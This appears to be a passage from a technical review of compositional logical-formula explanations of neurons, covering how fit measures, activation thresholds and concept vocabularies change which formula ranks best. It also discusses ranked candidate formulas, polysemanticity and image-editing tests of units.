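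Researchers should also combine the votes for formulas that have the same mask on the full dataset before deciding how stable the result is. Otherwise, if half the runs returned one version of the ball-pit formula and half returned the other, each version would seem to have only 50 per cent support, even though every run had found the same mask.

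## How the measure of fit, the activation range and the vocabulary change the ranking

So far, the best formula has nearly always meant the one with the highest IoU, computed on the unit's strongest activations with a fixed list of labels. Researchers choose the measure, the activation range and the labels before they rank any formulas, and a different choice can put a different formula first for the same unit.

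To show this in the twelve-location example, we need the unit's activations as well as its mask. Suppose the activation is 10 at the three bed locations, 6 on the white sofa, 5 on the bedroom floor and 0 everywhere else. If the unit fires when its activation is above 5, it fires at locations 1 to 4, as before.

### Five measures on one unit

IoU combines precision (the share of the formula's locations where the unit fires) and recall (the share of the unit's firing locations that the formula covers, which we called coverage earlier).

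Correlation and AUC use the activations themselves instead of the mask. Correlation measures how closely the activation rises and falls with the formula, from −1 to 1. For AUC, which INVERT uses, we compare random pairs of locations instead of images and count ties as half.

| Formula | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom AND white | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
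| bed OR sofa | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| bed | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| bedroom | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| white | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Correlation ranks "bedroom" first, ahead of the formula with a perfect IoU. The floor's activation of 5 is just below the threshold, so IoU counts the floor the same as a location with no activation, whereas covering the floor raises the correlation for "bedroom". For the same reason, "bedroom" and "white" differ in correlation even though they tie on IoU.

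Precision is the same for "bed" and "bedroom AND white", and recall is perfect for any formula that covers all four firing locations, however much else it covers. AUC gives three formulas the highest possible score.

Another common measure, F1, always ranks formulas in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU).

The choice of measure can also decide whether a longer formula beats a single label. In an earlier example, a label had a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.04, while a formula had 0.10 for both. The formula has the higher IoU, 0.053 to 0.037, but the label has the higher cosine similarity, 0.110 to 0.100. For two masks, cosine similarity is the square root of precision times recall. An imbalance between precision and recall lowers IoU more than it lowers cosine similarity, so some of the advantage of longer formulas may depend on using IoU.

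### Tests with missing and extra labels

To find out which measures researchers can rely on, Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept:

- The missing-labels test randomly removes about half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific.
- The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept is about twice as large, which makes it too general.

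The altered concept should fit the neuron less well. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues applied 18 measures to real neurons from image and language models, and to simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Passes overall |
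|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

The only other measures that passed were cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises the balance between precision and recall over all thresholds.

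Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. If a unit fires at 0.5 per cent of locations and matches its concept perfectly, removing half the labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5 but the AUC only from 1 to 0.999. The AUC hardly changes because the locations that lost their labels are few compared with the unlabelled locations where the unit is silent.

These results matter for formulas because leaving out an OR term makes a description too specific, and leaving out an AND condition makes it too general. If a measure barely changes when labels are missing, adding the second concept of a polysemantic unit does little to improve the score. That fits the earlier finding that INVERT usually preferred single classes until its users required formulas to cover a minimum share of images. Recall has the opposite problem, since adding an AND condition can never raise it.

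Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. They also compared the measures on neurons whose correct descriptions are known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They used each measure to score every pairing of a neuron with a description, then rated the measure on how well it ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. A rating of 1 means that every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, IoU at 0.81, precision at 0.80, INVERT's AUC at 0.76 and recall at 0.67.

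Oikarinen and colleagues think IoU does worse than correlation because turning activations into a mask discards information. The small gap between IoU and precision is probably misleading here. Precision doesn't penalize a formula for leaving out alternatives, but this rarely matters for output neurons, which each have one correct label. Polysemantic units in hidden layers would be a harder test.

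Correlation therefore looks like a good alternative to IoU, but the fast searches described earlier rely on limits for IoU, and a search for the highest correlation would need new limits.

### Counting images instead of locations

The detection accuracy of Makinwa and colleagues, described earlier as a stopping rule, is a version of precision that counts whole images. If we again divide the twelve-location example into photographs of the bedroom, the wall and the dark sofa, "bed" scores 1, because the unit fires on the bed in the only image that has one. "Bed OR sofa" holds in two images, but the unit fires in only one of them, so it scores 0.50, compared with 0.80 under ordinary precision.

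Three-concept formulas had higher IoU than single labels for nearly every unit in the four networks that Makinwa and colleagues tested. But single labels had higher detection accuracy for 56 per cent of units in ResNet-18, 38 per cent in AlexNet, 54 per cent in ResNet-50 and 56 per cent in DenseNet-161. Mean IoU rose and mean detection accuracy generally fell as the maximum formula length increased from one concept to ten.

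They argue that detection accuracy is fairer because longer formulas don't automatically score higher. But like other forms of precision, it may not increase when a formula adds a valid alternative, as we saw with "dog OR cat". It also favours large concepts, because one firing pixel is enough for success and a scene label covers the whole photograph.

Makinwa and colleagues also tried using detection accuracy to choose the final formula from those in the beam. This gave 438 of the 512 ResNet-18 units a single label. The correlation between the chosen formulas' scores and the network's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36 for detection accuracy and from 0.12 to 0.04 for IoU. They concluded that detection accuracy was better for stopping the search than for choosing its result.

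### Testing descriptions with generated images

*CoSy* compares a unit's responses to generated images with its responses to ordinary photographs. It reports AUC and the mean difference, which is the gap between the two average responses divided by the standard deviation of the responses to the photographs.

The choice between these two scores changes which description method ranks first. Across six networks, *CoSy* compares INVERT with CLIP-Dissect and with MILAN, which writes free-text descriptions. INVERT has the highest AUC on four networks, ties with CLIP-Dissect on one and scores below it on the other. CLIP-Dissect has the highest mean difference on five of the six. INVERT has a built-in advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC. MILAN's average AUC never exceeds 0.65, partly because its descriptions include vague phrases such as "white areas", which are hard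 to depict.

The comparison restricts INVERT to single concepts, so it doesn't show how well longer formulas would do. A formula with OR would need separate pictures for each alternative, because an average over all the pictures could hide an alternative that never activates the unit. To test "AND NOT blue", a researcher would also have to generate pictures of blue water and check that the unit responds less to them.

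Oikarinen and colleagues object that tests with generated images favour descriptions that are too specific, as we saw with "bed" and "bed OR sofa". The ordinary photographs have no labels to show which of them also match the description.

### Which activations count as firing

Changing the threshold can change the best formula as much as changing the measure. With activations of 10 on the bed, 6 on the white sofa and 5 on the floor, every choice below has a formula that fits perfectly:

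| Activations that count as firing | Locations | Shortest perfect formula |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 to 6 | bedroom |
| Above 5 | 1 to 4 | bedroom AND white |
| Above 6 | 1 to 3 | bed |
| Only 6 | 4 | bedroom AND sofa |
| Only 5 | 5, 6 | bedroom AND NOT white |

A lower threshold also lets large concepts score higher. At the usual threshold, a colour that covers 10 per cent of all locations can't score above 0.05, but it could score up to 1 if the unit fired at 10 per cent of locations.

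Not every paper uses the usual threshold. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies beam search and IoU to networks that learn to act by trial and error, and suggests counting a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. In our example, this threshold would give "bedroom".

In Clustered Compositional Explanations, La Rosa and colleagues split a unit's non-zero activations into five bands, instead of choosing one threshold, and find a formula for each band. K-means clustering groups similar activation values, and each group's smallest and largest values are the limits of a band. The researchers chose five bands because using more mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the scores. They find the formulas with the usual beam search, allowing up to three concepts in each.

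Here are the average results for ResNet-18. A band is "unspecialised" if it receives one of the generic labels, mostly colours, that we found earlier in untrained networks.

| Band | IoU | Recall | Precision | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest activations) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (highest activations) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

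The band with the best IoU has the least informative labels. Larger masks have a higher IoU by chance, so using IoU to decide which band matters most would be a mistake.

The unspecialised activations seem to be those near zero, not necessarily the lowest. ResNet-18 passes its activations through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its near-zero activations fall into the lowest band. The DenseNet-161 layer that La Rosa and colleagues tested has no ReLU and can produce negative values, so its near-zero activations fall into the middle band. That band was unspecialised for 95 per cent of units, compared with 5 per cent for each of the other two.

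La Rosa and colleagues also found that in ReLU networks, low activation bands match general concepts such as buildings or sky, while higher bands match more specific objects. They call this progressive specialisation. Unit 455, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific settings as activation rises, but unit 368 matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

Part of this pattern may come from how researchers enlarge activation maps. Enlarging creates smooth peaks, so activation falls gradually around each one. A unit that responded only to windmills could therefore have middling activations in the sky around them. La Rosa and colleagues observe that low activations often surround the objects that high activations cover. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the windmill and checking whether the activation in the surrounding sky disappears.

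In a formula for a middle band, NOT can exclude a concept that activates the unit more strongly, so it doesn't always mean that the concept suppresses the unit. In the example, "bedroom AND NOT white" describes where the activation is exactly 5. It excludes white things because they belong to higher bands, and the unit is most active on the white bed.

La Rosa and colleagues judged 85 per cent of the units they inspected to be polysemantic when they considered all five activation bands, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas reported for the highest activations. The figures aren't directly comparable, since unrelated concepts are much more likely to appear across five formulas than in one. La Rosa and colleagues also say that the judgements are subjective.

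*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), by contrast, deliberately penalises features whose activation strength encodes several concepts. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to represent one concept. The evaluation matches features to labelled image concepts by F1, using a single on-or-off mask. This suits the goal of separating concepts cleanly, but someone who wants to know what an existing unit does will learn more from the activation bands.

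### Six qualities of a formula

Because IoU can mislead in these ways, La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting six qualities together. IoU, precision and recall are three of them, and the others work with whole images:

- Sample coverage is essentially the detection accuracy of Makinwa and colleagues, calculated for one band.
- Explanation coverage is the share of images with activations in the band where at least some of those activations are inside the formula's mask.
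- Label masking hides everything in an image except the parts that match the formula, and then measures how similar the unit's activations remain.

Label masking is the only one of the six that changes the network's input, so it can help show whether the unit responds to the labelled object or to its surroundings. For the highest activations of ResNet-18, average label masking fell from 0.62 for single labels to 0.57 for three-concept formulas. Average sample coverage also fell, from 0.58 to 0.53, even though the longer formulas had a higher IoU. Units vary widely around these averages, but they show that raising IoU doesn't necessarily improve the other qualities.

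### When the right label is missing

Changing the vocabulary can also change which formula ranks first. If we remove "bedroom" from the example, "bedroom AND white" can no longer be formed, and the best formula with up to two concepts becomes "bed OR sofa". A reader might conclude that the unit responds to sofas in general, although it does not activate on one of the two sofas in the example.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* describes a unit that appeared to respond to shops or shop windows, neither of which had a label in ADE20K. The search returned related concepts such as "trade name" and "brand", with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose.

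They could do this without annotating any images because a segmentation model, CAT-Seg, made the masks. Given a user's list of concepts, the model assigns each pixel to the concept that seems most likely.

The earlier comparison of human and model masks for ADE20K covered only the highest activations of the ResNet-18. We can extend it to all five activation bands to see how much the source of the masks matters.

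| Band | IoU with human masks | IoU with model masks | Labels in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest activations) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | – | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest activations) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

(The published scores for model masks in band 3 are identical to those in band 2, which is probably a copying error, so we have left that value out.)

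The segmentation model's masks give similar or better scores, but almost half the labels in the highest band are different. The network, images and vocabulary are the same, so these differences come only from how people and the segmentation model label and outline things. When several formulas fit almost equally well, small changes in the masks can put a different one first.

Many of the replacements are harmless, such as one unit's change from "CD player" to "video player". Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labels vertical tanks as arcade machines. The researchers estimate that 12 per cent of all the concepts differ in level of detail, such as "mountain" where the other source has "hill". For another 19 per cent, the mismatched concepts rarely or never appear in the same images, so those formulas probably describe something different about the unit.

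Labels can also fail because the images are wrong for the network. The researchers examined a ResNet-50 trained only to recognise bird species. They had no suitable human masks for it, so they used ADE20K's scenes and labels. One formula in the highest band included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, several times higher than typical scores for the strongest activations of a scene classifier. The score may correctly measure how the unit reacts to pool tables, but it doesn't help explain how the network recognises birds.

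With photographs of birds and a suitable list of species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU in the highest band was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for ADE20K. The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 5. The average for the bird network was 4.30 with the new list and 1.51 with ADE20K. A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary scored higher than the new list, 3.83 against 3.32, on whether the concepts appeared in the active areas. But its labels included "bird" and "animal", which are hard to reject in a photograph of a bird. Recall has a similar limitation, because it doesn't fall when a label is too general.

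The researchers argue that users can safely add concepts because the search will discard any that don't improve the fit. This is guaranteed only when new labels leave the old masks unchanged. CAT-Seg gives each pixel only one concept from each list, so adding "shop window" may take pixels away from "window" and change the score of every formula that contains it, which could lower the best score. Users who choose new concepts by looking at the images where a unit fires should check the resulting formula on different images, since they may have fitted the vocabulary to chance features of the first set.

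### Formulas for language models

The same problems arise with formulas for language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It studies attention heads, the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier words. Under a typical rule, a feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If", and a full description joins many such rules with OR.

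Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 rules described most features well, although higher-layer features needed more rules and the fit was worse. They also found absence rules, which work rather like AND NOT, in more than a quarter of first-layer features. For example, "Montreal" may suppress a feature that otherwise promotes "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks". People can easily miss such exceptions when they look only at texts that activate the feature.

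The ranking of rules depends on the method used to choose them. Friedman and colleagues ranked rules either by the size of the model's internal weights or by each rule's estimated effect on the feature in a small set of texts. Ranking by estimated effect gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision.

Their scores probably make the rules look more precise than they are. For each feature, they used the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts in which the feature was inactive, and kept half of each for evaluation. Suppose a feature is active in 1 per cent of all texts, and its rules match 90 per cent of the active texts and 10 per cent of the inactive ones. Precision, the share of matched texts in which the feature is active, would be 0.90 in a balanced sample but only 0.08 over all texts, because inactive texts are far more common. Oikarinen and colleagues found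 a similar problem with correlation, which failed the extra-labels test when they calculated it from a mixture of highly active and random inputs.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write the formula instead of searching for it. Their notation can specify an exact word, a word in all its forms or a category such as colours. It can also join alternatives, put items in sequence or restrict them to a context such as politics. These descriptions scored about as well as ordinary sentences on features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B.

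Boggust and colleagues use several measures because each has its own bias. Descriptions that are slightly too narrow still score well when a language model generates new texts from them, while slightly too broad descriptions still score well when the model uses them to recognise texts that activate the feature.

The formal notation also made descriptions more repeatable, but they still usually varied between samples. When Boggust and colleagues described the same features repeatedly from different random samples of activating text, descriptions in this notation were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0.0 per cent for two methods that produce ordinary sentences. Some of the remaining differences may be only in wording, since they note that many valid descriptions in their notation can fit the same feature.

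## What a ranked set of candidate formulas shows about a neuron

Because a different formula can easily come first, the top-ranked formula alone is a poor summary of what we know about a unit. We can learn more by comparing all the formulas that fit nearly as well, looking at both their scores and where they hold. As before, it helps to group formulas with the same mask and drop any with a concept that adds nothing.

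### What the candidates have in common

If a concept appears in every candidate, they may all require it, or it may be enough to satisfy each of them. For unit 5 of the DenseNet-161, La Rosa and Gilpin report "(blue OR highway) AND mountain", with an IoU of 0.0386, and "(mountain AND blue) AND NOT coast", with an IoU of 0.0380. Both require "mountain". For unit 41 of the ResNet-18, "butcher's shop" is enough to satisfy either of the two formulas, but neither requires it, since one also holds on pink mountains and the other on rubble and meat.

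Comparing words can also miss what the candidates share. In the twelve-location example, these three formulas all score 1:

- bedroom AND white
- (bed OR sofa) AND bedroom
- (bed OR sofa) AND white

No concept appears in all three formulas, yet they hold at exactly the same locations. So it is safer to look for a shared core in the candidates' masks, by finding the locations they all cover.

We can test how much the fit depends on one concept by removing it from the vocabulary and searching again. In the example, we can remove any one of the four labels and still find a formula of up to three concepts that scores 1. So neither "bedroom" nor "white" is necessary, although a reader who saw only "bedroom AND white" would assume that both were.

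A core shared only by the last few formulas in a beam is weaker evidence, because the search may have built them all from the same concept.

### Candidates that run from narrow to broad

Sometimes the candidates' masks are nested. In the example, the formulas with up to two concepts that score at least 0.75 produce three different masks. All three cover the bed, two also cover the white sofa, and one also covers the dark sofa. The bed clearly belongs in the description, and the only doubt is whether the category also includes the white sofa or both sofas.

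The formulas for DenseNet unit 5 are nested too. Anything that satisfies "(mountain AND blue) AND NOT coast" also satisfies "(blue OR highway) AND mountain". The broader formula also covers blue mountains on coasts and mountains of other colours in highway scenes.

The broader formula has the higher score, so by the ratio rule, the locations it adds must include at least one firing location for every 26 silent ones. This means the unit fires at more than 3.7 per cent of them, over seven times its overall rate of 0.5 per cent. A researcher could therefore report the narrowest formula, the broadest one and the firing rate at the locations that only the broadest one covers.

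Candidate formulas can agree and still describe only a small part of what a unit does. At an IoU of 0.0386, a formula whose mask is as large as the unit's covers only about 7 per cent of the locations where the unit fires. Mountains may be one of several things that activate unit 5.

### Rival descriptions and separate roles

When neither of two candidate formulas is more general than the other, they may describe the same activity or different parts of it. To find out which, we can compare the firing locations each one covers.

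"Bedroom" and "white" both cover all four firing locations in the example, so they are competing descriptions of the unit. Suppose the unit instead fires at locations 5 to 8, on the bedroom floor and the white wall. "Bedroom AND NOT white" covers the floor and "white AND NOT bedroom" covers the wall. Both formulas score 0.50, but they share no firing locations, so we need both to describe the unit.

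Several recent methods give each unit more than one description and intend the descriptions to be true together. *NeuronScope* groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron in a language model and describes each group. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also gives a language-model feature several descriptions where one would be too simple. In a ranked set of formulas, however, each candidate is a rival attempt to describe the whole unit. Reading the candidates as a list of the unit's roles would make almost any unit look polysemantic.

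A ranked list of single labels may be hard to interpret. For unit 56 of the ResNet-18, the three best labels from CLIP-Dissect are an inn, a hunting lodge and a hotel breakfast area, all indoors. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the list doesn't show how these concepts relate to each other. Their formula for the unit, "(table OR chair) AND dining room", specifies a relation.

Even candidates that cover separate firing locations don't prove that a unit is polysemantic. The floor and the wall in the example are both large flat surfaces, so the unit could be responding to that single concept, which has no label.

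### Telling an abstraction from a mixture

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the 128 ResNet-18 units that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand. They judged 31 per cent to be polysemantic and found three kinds of meaningful unit among the other 69 per cent.

| Judgement | Units | Share of the 88 meaningful units |
|---|---|---|
| One theme, with related words (such as towers or bathrooms) | 50 | 57% |
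| One visual theme, but no obvious link between the words | 28 | 32% |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | 11% |
| Polysemantic | 40 | – |

(Mu and Andreas give the third share as 12 per cent, but ten out of 88 is closer to 11.)

The vertical-rails unit, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", belongs in the second row.

This inspection covered one formula per unit instead of a set of candidates, but it still shows the risk of judging a unit only by the words in its formula. Of the 68 units with seemingly unrelated concepts, 40 were judged polysemantic and 28 had a visual theme. Calling all 68 polysemantic would be wrong for 41 per cent of them.

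The scores don't help much either. Mu and Andreas published their judgements and formulas for units 0 to 39 without selecting the best examples, so we can compare the average IoU for each kind of unit:

| Judgement | Units | One concept | Up to three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theme, related words | 15 | 0.068 | 0.101 |
| One theme, visible only in the images | 12 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Polysemantic | 13 | 0.048 | 0.068 |

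Units with related words score higher, probably because themes that people have words for are more likely to be labelled. But units with a purely visual theme score almost the same as polysemantic ones, and extra concepts improve both by similar amounts. The scores therefore don't separate visual units from polysemantic ones, though with so few units, small differences could go unnoticed.

Some of the individual formulas are even more misleading:

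| Unit | Three-concept formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (auditorium OR movie theater) OR proscenium theater | screens |
| 17 | (auditorium OR conference center) OR movie theater | flat areas |
| 18 | (badlands OR needleleaf forest) OR slot machine | polysemantic: rocks, forests and other things |
| 27 | (cockpit OR wave) OR viaduct | dome-like things |
| 36 | (boat OR ship) OR aircraft carrier | complex white structures |

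Units 3 and 17 have nearly the same formula but received different descriptions. It isn't clear from the words why unit 27 has a theme and unit 18 doesn't. Unit 36 looks like a simple ship detector from its formula, but the ten-concept version adds lighthouses, roller coasters and water towers.

A rival formula can also make a neuron look like a different kind of unit. Unit 39 seems to be the same unit in both papers, since its number and three of its concepts match, though the scores differ slightly. One of its formulas suggests bedding, while another adds pool tables and swimming pools. After seeing the images, Mu and Andreas described the unit as responding to flat surfaces. The disagreement between the formulas was a useful sign that neither captured this theme.

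These judgements are imperfect. Mu and Andreas don't report whether several people judged each unit independently, and a determined viewer can find a theme in many collections of images. Barez and colleagues define concepts broadly enough to include ones with no natural human description, and note that polysemantic neurons respond to concepts that seem unrelated to people. On that definition, some of the 40 "polysemantic" units might respond to a single property that people don't recognise.

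Polysemanticity also varies by layer. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compares two layers of an image network and finds much higher polysemanticity scores in the deeper one. The 31 per cent figure comes from a network's last convolutional layer, so it may not apply to earlier layers.

An automatic measure needs no human judges. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents a neuron's example inputs as vectors, divides them into two clusters, and measures how much the clusters differ in direction. But the result depends on what the vectors capture. If they mainly encode kinds of object, the vectors for a cradle and a bus will be far apart even if the neuron responds to the rails on both.

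### When no candidate fits well

Of units 0 to 39, 14 have no single label that reaches the conventional cut-off of 0.04. With formulas of three concepts, only units 34 and 35 are still below the cut-off, and both stay below it with formulas of ten.

A low-scoring formula can still sound like a clear description. Unit 34's formula, "(child's room OR dorm room) OR youth hostel", suggests places where young people sleep, but its IoU is only 0.032, and Mu and Andreas judged the unit to be a polysemantic mixture of beds and shelves. A formula with a score this low is weak evidence of what the unit detects.

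La Rosa and Gilpin suggest two explanations for units without a good formula. The unit's activations may be unspecialised and carry little information about any concept, or the search may be too restricted to find a formula for what the unit responds to. The vocabulary of labelled concepts is one such restriction.

The ceiling on a unit's score, which we calculated earlier from the cells, can help us choose the next step. If it is high, we can try a longer or differently built formula and check it on other images. If it is low, we should look at the images and add the labels that seem to be missing.

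If new labels don't help either, the unit may be unspecialised, or it may respond to something nobody has thought to label. We can't tell which from the failed search. Barez and colleagues say that concepts that matter to a model but don't fit human categories are underexplored.

### Whether a set is worth reading

Reporting a set of formulas gives readers more work, as La Rosa and Gilpin warn. Fifty formulas for each of 512 units would be 25,600 formulas to read. A set may also reflect the images more than the unit. Beds are usually in bedrooms, so formulas with "bed" and formulas with "bedroom" will often score about the same whatever the unit does.

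Correlated labels are a good reason to report the other high-ranking formulas, because reporting only the top one hides the uncertainty without reducing it. If beds and other bedroom objects appear together too often in the dataset to tell which the neuron responds to, a researcher who reports only "bed" is making a claim that the data don't support.

Formulas with the same mask can differ only on combinations of labels that don't appear in the dataset, so choosing between them matters most to someone who wants to know how the network behaves in new settings or on altered images.

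A short summary can relieve most of the burden of reading a set of formulas. For the example, a researcher could write: "The unit fires on the white bed and the white sofa in the bedroom. White things in bedrooms, furniture in bedrooms and white furniture fit equally well." This also makes clear what to test next. Neither Mu and Andreas nor La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether readers predict a unit's behaviour better from a set than from one formula, so the benefit to readers is plausible but unproven.

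### Images that separate the candidates

We have already used a brown sofa in a bedroom to narrow down the perfect formulas. Together with two other images, it separates the three listed above, because each image satisfies exactly one of them:

| New image | bedroom AND white | (bed OR sofa) AND bedroom | (bed OR sofa) AND white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dresser in a bedroom | yes | no | no |
| White sofa outside a bedroom | no | no | yes |
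| Brown sofa in a bedroom | no | yes | no |

If the unit fires on both the dresser and the white sofa, all three formulas are wrong. Of the ten perfect formulas with up to three concepts, only "(bedroom OR sofa) AND white" would still fit.

The most useful first image divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. A brown bed in a bedroom satisfies five of the ten formulas. If we choose each later image in the light of the earlier results, four images are enough to identify any of the ten:

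1. Show a brown bed in a bedroom and a white bed outside one. The two results leave two or three formulas.
2. If the unit fired on neither, show the brown sofa in a bedroom. Otherwise, show the white dresser in a bedroom.
3. If two formulas still remain, show one more image on which they differ.

This assumes that one of the ten formulas is correct and that the unit always follows it, but real units are less consistent. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, only 25 of 64 neurons reached 80 per cent on the images that matched their labels, and 24 of those also significantly separated matching images from others.

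We therefore need several images of each kind. If a unit responds to 80 per cent of matching images, the chance that it responds to none of three independent ones is less than 1 per cent. If it responds to only 20 per cent, we need 21 images to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

Editing an existing image gives better control than finding a new one, because the background stays the same. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tests which regions of the human brain represent a concept, using images of the concept, copies edited to remove only the concept, and images of other things that tend to occur with it. It reports that a large fraction of the regions identified would have been false positives without these comparisons. The same design could test a possible "bed" unit with images of a bedroom, the same bedroom with the bed removed, and other bedroom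 furniture.

An exclusion such as "AND NOT blue" needs its own test. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes monkey visual neurons in words, including what should suppress them, and generates images from the descriptions. A model of each neuron then predicts its response, which should be unusually low for the suppressive images. For "AND NOT blue", a lower response to blue water than to other water would support the exclusion but wouldn't prove that blue suppresses the unit.

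Edited images can look unnatural, and a unit may react to the edit instead of the object. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) defends synthetic images by arguing that an explanation should hold for all inputs. That is reasonable for a formula meant as a general rule, but controls are still needed. Pasting in an irrelevant object of the same size would show how much of the response comes from the pasting.

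### Copy-paste tests

Mu and Andreas used formulas to design crude image edits that change a network's prediction. They chose a kind of scene, found units with large weights for it, and looked for suspicious concepts in those units' formulas. One unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor.

| Edit | Change in prediction | How reliable it was |
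|---|---|---|
| Make the water in a swimming hole blue | swimming hole → grotto | Also worked in several other networks |
| Paste an igloo into a corridor | corridor → clean room | Worked at many sizes and positions, but not across networks |
| Paste a cradle into a street | street → fire escape | Less reliable when the size and position varied |
| Paste laundry machines onto a forest path | forest path → viaduct | Sometimes produced another class, such as aqueduct |

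The original prediction generally did not change if the pasted object was too small. Mu and Andreas note that size and position are harder to vary for the blue water, which isn't a pasted object.

They also edited sentences. One unit in a language model fires when "nobody" appears in the second sentence of a pair. The model correctly predicted that "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neutral", but the model predicted a contradiction.

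These edits show that researchers can use formulas to find real weaknesses in a network. The edits are weaker evidence about what a particular unit detects, because Mu and Andreas don't report how many edits failed, and the published tests record the network's prediction, not the change in the unit's activation.

Blue water changed the predictions of several networks trained on the same photographs, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign of bias in the training data. The other networks don't contain this unit, so the more widely the effect appears, the less it depends on anything unique to the unit. The igloo changed the prediction only in the network they had examined, which makes it better evidence for something specific to that network.

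The igloo test also doesn't settle whether the unit responds to an abstraction or a mixture. A clean room and an igloo are both white and fairly smooth, so the unit might respond to smooth white surfaces, not to igloos as such. Testing a plain white dome and a dark igloo would help to separate these explanations. The cradle test has the same problem for the vertical-rails unit, because both "rails" and the original formula predict a response to a cradle. A bare row of vertical bars and a cradle with solid sides would be better tests.

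### What activates a unit and what the unit changes

Overlap doesn't show what a unit causes later in the network. A unit could match "snow" perfectly and have almost no influence on any prediction.

Switching a unit off, as Bau and colleagues did with scene classifiers, measures its influence but doesn't show which of several rival formulas is right. Removing the unit has the same effect whether the right description is "white things in bedrooms" or "furniture in bedrooms". To learn both what a unit detects and what it does, researchers need to change the image and the unit separately.

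In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, we can calculate exactly how much one unit contributes to a change in prediction. The network averages each unit's map, multiplies the average by a weight for each class, and adds up the results from all 512 units. Suppose that pasting in the igloo raises the unit's average activation by 2, and that its weight is 0.3 higher for "clean room" than for "corridor". The unit then raises the score for "clean room" by 0.6 relative to "corridor". If "corridor" was ahead by 3 before the edit, other units must account for most of the change. Mu and Andreas report the weights of important units but not this calculation.

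This arithmetic isn't enough for a unit in an earlier layer, because the unit's influence passes through further layers. Researchers can instead show the network the edited image while holding the unit at the activation it had on the original image. If the prediction returns to "corridor", the change in prediction depended on the unit.

Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. They add that the lack of a formula doesn't prove the concept is absent, since a network can spread a concept over many units.
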